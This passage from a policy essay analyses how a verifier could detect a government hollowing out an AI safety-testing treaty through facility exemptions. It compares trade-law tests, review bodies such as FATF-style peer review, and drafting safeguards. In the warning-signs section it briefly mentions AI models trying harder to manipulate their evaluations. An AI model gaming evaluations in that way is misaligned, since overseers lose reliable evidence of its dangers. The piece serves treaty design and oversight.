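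The contrast is also weaker evidence than it looks. The ministry accredits data centres, not individual runs, and it accredited those of four of the seven laboratories. Four laboratories picked at random would include all three favourites in 4 of 35 cases, or about 11 percent. The odds would be only about 1 in 1,400 if the ministry had picked 14 of the 20 runs at random and happened to include all 12 of the favourites' runs, but it did not choose run by run. There could also be an innocent reason, such as the state having invested in the largest data centres years ago.

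The verifier can learn more from the act's design. Suppose the state owns 10 to 14 percent of each accredited data centre, and 8 or 9 percent of two that don't qualify. The ownership threshold then falls just below the state's stakes in the favoured centres, much as Chile's tax began to rise just above the strength of ordinary pisco. Suppose also that the ministry accredits a facility after checking its accounts, fire precautions and power supply, none of which has to do with whether a model is dangerous.

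A ministry can favour a laboratory under neutral criteria by answering it in a week and its rivals in a year, so the verifier should also ask how long each laboratory waited and which ones got help with their applications. Unequal help of this kind counted against the European Union in the seal case, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

The government says that the state already supervises any data centre it partly owns. The verifier asks for records of this supervision and finds that the state's directors read the accounts but never asked about safety tests. This explanation therefore fails, for much the same reason as the American explanation for exempting menthol cigarettes.

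For the seventh step, the partner could propose that the facilities hire their own testers to apply the treaty's standard. The state would still supervise, and the testers would test all 20 runs. In WTO disputes over Article XX exceptions, the complaining state usually suggests an alternative like this, and the defending state then has to explain why it is not reasonably available. Critics can nearly always think of a better law afterwards, so the verifier should count only alternatives that the government could have adopted at a similar cost.

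By now the verifier can be almost certain that the treaty has lost most of its effect, and fairly confident that the government wanted this. The verifier can ask for the tests to resume because of the harm alone, but also needs good evidence of intent before publicly accusing the government of bad faith.

| What the verifier has established | Response |
|---|---|
| An unexplained fall in tests | A written question, with thirty days to answer |
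| A real loss of testing and no good reason for it | A request to test the exempt runs while the parties negotiate |
| A workable alternative that the government refuses | A formal finding, with a deadline for amending the act |
| Strong, independent evidence that the government meant to defeat the treaty | Loss of some of the treaty's benefits |

Those benefits have to be something other than safety tests. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the international agencies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons help their members with peaceful uses of the technology, and suggests that AI agreements could provide for sharing safe applications in a similar way. The other parties could then withhold that kind of help.

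### The innocent twin

Now suppose another country passes the same act, but the science ministry's inspectorate tests all 14 exempt runs to the same standard. The treaty's testing agency still reports six tests, and the ministry has still exempted all 12 of the favourites' runs and two of the other eight. Even the 10 percent line has a good explanation, because under this country's company law a 10 percent stake gives the state the right to enter and inspect a facility.

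A verifier who counted the agency's reports at step 4, instead of the tests themselves, would wrongly condemn a country where every large run still undergoes a test.

The verifier should still check the claim about the standard, perhaps by retesting a small random sample of the 14 models. If the inspectorate had done its work badly on seven of them, a sample of three would miss the problem about one time in ten, and a sample of five about one time in a hundred.

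The truth may well lie between the two countries. Suppose the inspectorate uses a shorter test, which catches 60 percent of the dangerous models that the full test would catch. Its 14 short tests are then worth about 8.4 full ones. Adding the agency's six gives 14.4 out of 20, so the treaty has lost 28 percent of its effect instead of 70 percent. The inspectorate could fix this by using the full test, without anyone having to discuss motives.

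The twin also shows why the first step needs care. If the treaty's purpose is only to get models tested, the twin does no harm. If the treaty is also meant to reassure the partner, the twin weakens it, because the partner now sees six results instead of 20. In that case, the inspectorate should send its results to the partner as well.

### The verdict under each legal test

A verifier could reach different verdicts on the same facts under the three main approaches in trade law.

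| Approach | The act as passed | The innocent twin | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects only | Condemned | Cleared if the verifier counts tests, condemned if it counts the agency's reports | Condemns a harmless measure because of a poor count |
| Aims and effects | Probably condemned | Cleared | Clears a careless government, or one that hides its aim well |
| Non-violation complaint | The partner probably wins | The partner loses, or wins only access to the missing results | Depends on what the partner knew when it signed |

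An effects-only test is the simplest, but the verifier has to decide which effect counts. For a safety treaty, it is the loss of tests. A trade panel would look instead at the disadvantage to the four other laboratories, and it would probably object only if some of them were foreign. The government could then comply by exempting those laboratories' last six runs as well, which would leave no tests at all.

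The twin passes the aims-and-effects test, as it should. The act as adopted would probably fail, given the 10 percent line and the supervision that never happened. But if the ministry had chosen the even-handed version, which leaves only five tests, the contrast between favourites and others would disappear, along with some of the best evidence of the government's aim. A government can therefore improve its chances of passing the aims-and-effects test by doing more damage, as long as it spreads the exemptions evenly.

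In a non-violation complaint, the government would point out that the treaty expressly allows exemptions for public facilities. The partner could answer that no such facility was training large models when it signed, so it reasonably expected close to 20 tests a year. That answer should be enough, because the act came after the signing. If the government had published the same act a month before the signing, the partner would probably lose, even though the act would eliminate just as many tests.

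The best rule for an AI treaty is probably an effects test in which the verifier counts real tests and then gives the government a chance to justify the loss. Evidence of purpose would still matter at step 8, when the verifier chooses a response.

### Who could run the procedure?

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on the legal site Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their second essay on the site, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that constraints on how developers build and deploy frontier AI can be open to verification, reporting and independent audit.

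But an audit of the accredited facilities could find nothing wrong, because the agency tested six runs, the ministry accredited the facilities behind the other 14, and the government reported both figures correctly. The auditor would also need the power to ask whether the exemption defeats the treaty's purpose, and the parties would have to agree on who gets that power.

One candidate is a standing panel of experts. Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, proposes independent panels of government and industry members that would judge real-world outcomes, because she expects technical rules to be obsolete within months. Such a panel would examine the 14 untested runs as well as the paperwork.

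Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose giving the work to a network of national AI safety institutes with the power to pause development. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) calls on governments to give such institutes money and formal powers before a crisis. The institutes have the skills, but each belongs to a government and could have to judge its own ministry. Experts from industry may have worked for the laboratories involved. The US and Chinese governments seem unlikely to let a foreign panel pause their laboratories, though either might accept one that only publishes opinions.

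A bilateral commission would be easier to set up, since the two countries already have a dialogue. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American think tank IAPS, describes a coordinating group with technical subgroups, which would consult after an incident and review what happened. The parties could ask the same group to review exemptions. A commission can protect secrets, and neither side has to submit to outsiders.

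Its weakness is that neither member can outvote the other. Asia Society expects disputes over intent, access and verification to make any talks between the United States and China fragile. The think tank's model is a 1998 agreement under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. China cancelled those meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024. A state that didn't want to discuss its accredited facilities could also cancel meetings.

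The third option is peer review, in which officials from several countries examine another member's record. The best-known example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its members include the United States and China. Wagman used to chair the FATF's risk group, so she is recommending a system she helped to run.

FATF gives each country one set of marks for whether its laws match 40 recommendations and another for whether they achieve 11 practical outcomes. This is about as close as any existing body comes to grading the letter and the effect of a commitment separately.

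A country can adopt rules without applying them effectively. A&O Shearman's *Financial Action Task Force Publishes Report on Effectiveness of FATF Standards* (2022) reports that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily implemented FATF's recommendations by 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. FATF's own report praised this progress but found that many countries still struggled to act effectively. FATF's review of China found that the country had failed to carry out measures against shell companies effectively, according to FDD (2019), a hawkish Washington think tank. AML Intelligence (2025) reports that FATF now puts countries on its public lists for such failures as well as for gaps in their laws.

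Peer review has its own problems. AML Intelligence says critics often accuse FATF of letting politics influence its reviews and lists. RUSI's *Opening the Door* describes a long "culture of privacy" and says the United Kingdom is the first country to open its review to outside researchers. FATF also depends on banks, which become more careful with countries it criticises, as the FACT Coalition, an American campaign group, explains. No group does this for AI yet, although large customers or insurers might.

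FATF's reviews come roughly every six years, which would be much too slow for AI. Wagman argues that a state will hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival is holding back too. An invented example shows why the time between reviews matters. Suppose a year is worth 3 points to a state if both sides hold back, 1 point if both race, and 4 points if it races secretly while the other holds back. Over six years, honest restraint is worth 18 points. Secretly racing under an exemption that nobody notices for six years is worth 24. If a yearly review exposes the exemption after the first year and both sides then race, cheating is worth only 4 + 5 = 9. With these numbers, cheating is worth more than restraint only if it stays hidden for more than four years.

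The most realistic start for the United States and China is probably a bilateral commission that must refer any question it can't settle within sixty days to a small expert panel. Each side could name one expert, and the two experts could choose a chair from a third country. If the panel's opinion were public but not binding, neither government would give up much. Peer review makes more sense once other countries join, because two rivals who review each other will seldom agree on the results.

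### Warning signs that start a review

A panel also needs a trigger to start its work. Under Wagman's pact, the parties would agree in advance on signs that AI is approaching dangerous abilities faster than safeguards can keep up, and would slow or pause certain kinds of development when those signs appear. Her examples include AI systems that do more and more AI research by themselves, models that try harder to manipulate their evaluations, rapid progress towards dangerous biological or hacking skills, and unusual jumps in computing use.

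The accredited facilities would undermine this pact without changing any of its terms. A verifier can learn about manipulated evaluations or hacking skills only if somebody evaluates the model, and nobody evaluates the 14 exempt models. The signs based on computing use would still work, but the parties would see fewer warnings in the year after the act and might conclude that AI had become safer.

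The parties could reduce this risk by treating a high share of exempt runs as a warning sign in itself. In the invented case, the share rises from zero to 70 percent in a year. If the treaty required a review whenever it passed 20 percent, the fifth exempt run would trigger one without the partner having to accuse anyone. The innocent twin would also trigger a review, but its government could end it quickly by handing over the inspectorate's results.

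### Lessons for drafters

The treaty should state its purpose in terms that a verifier can measure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the advance of dangerous AI capabilities. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that Article I bars members from developing AI that may lead to superintelligence, while other articles set thresholds above which training is monitored or banned. Putting the aim first makes it harder for a state to defend a suspect measure on the ground that it stays below a threshold. But two governments could argue for years about what "may lead to superintelligence".

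A testing treaty can be more concrete. It could, for example, require every large training run to be tested to the standard in the annex, whoever does the testing and wherever the run takes place, and require that all parties see the result. Under that wording, an exemption could excuse a facility from dealing with the national agency but not from the test. The act as passed would break the treaty, and the innocent twin would comply once the inspectorate shared its results.

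Thresholds need review dates because developers keep learning to train models with less computing power. Each review should also include a check for creative accounting. A laboratory might report one long training run as two shorter ones. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicts that strict rules will encourage such accounting.

A review date alone won't help if either party can block a change. The drafters could make the threshold fall automatically unless both parties agree to keep it, so a party that wanted to keep the old number would have to persuade the other. If the threshold fell as fast as the amount of computing developers need to reach a given ability, it would go on covering the same abilities. But regulators could end up with far more models to test than they can manage, and a party that wanted to overwhelm them could refuse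 to agree to keep the threshold where it is.

Even a yearly review may come too late. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from an American advocacy group, would have leading developers report every quarter on how far AI is automating their research, and report any material change within four business days. The plan's reason is that such automation could make development too fast for any fixed review cycle. An international treaty could keep its yearly review and also let either party call an emergency review after such a report.

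Finally, governments should have to give notice of each exemption before it takes effect, and each exemption should expire after a year unless the government renews it with reasons. The drafters could also cap exemptions at, for example, 10 percent of a country's large runs. Under that cap, the ministry in the invented case could have exempted only two of the country's 20 runs, and a third exemption would have been an ordinary breach. To exempt all 14 lawfully, the country would have needed 140 large runs, which no government would pay for just to stay under the cap. The drawback is that some governments will treat the cap as an allowance and use all of it.
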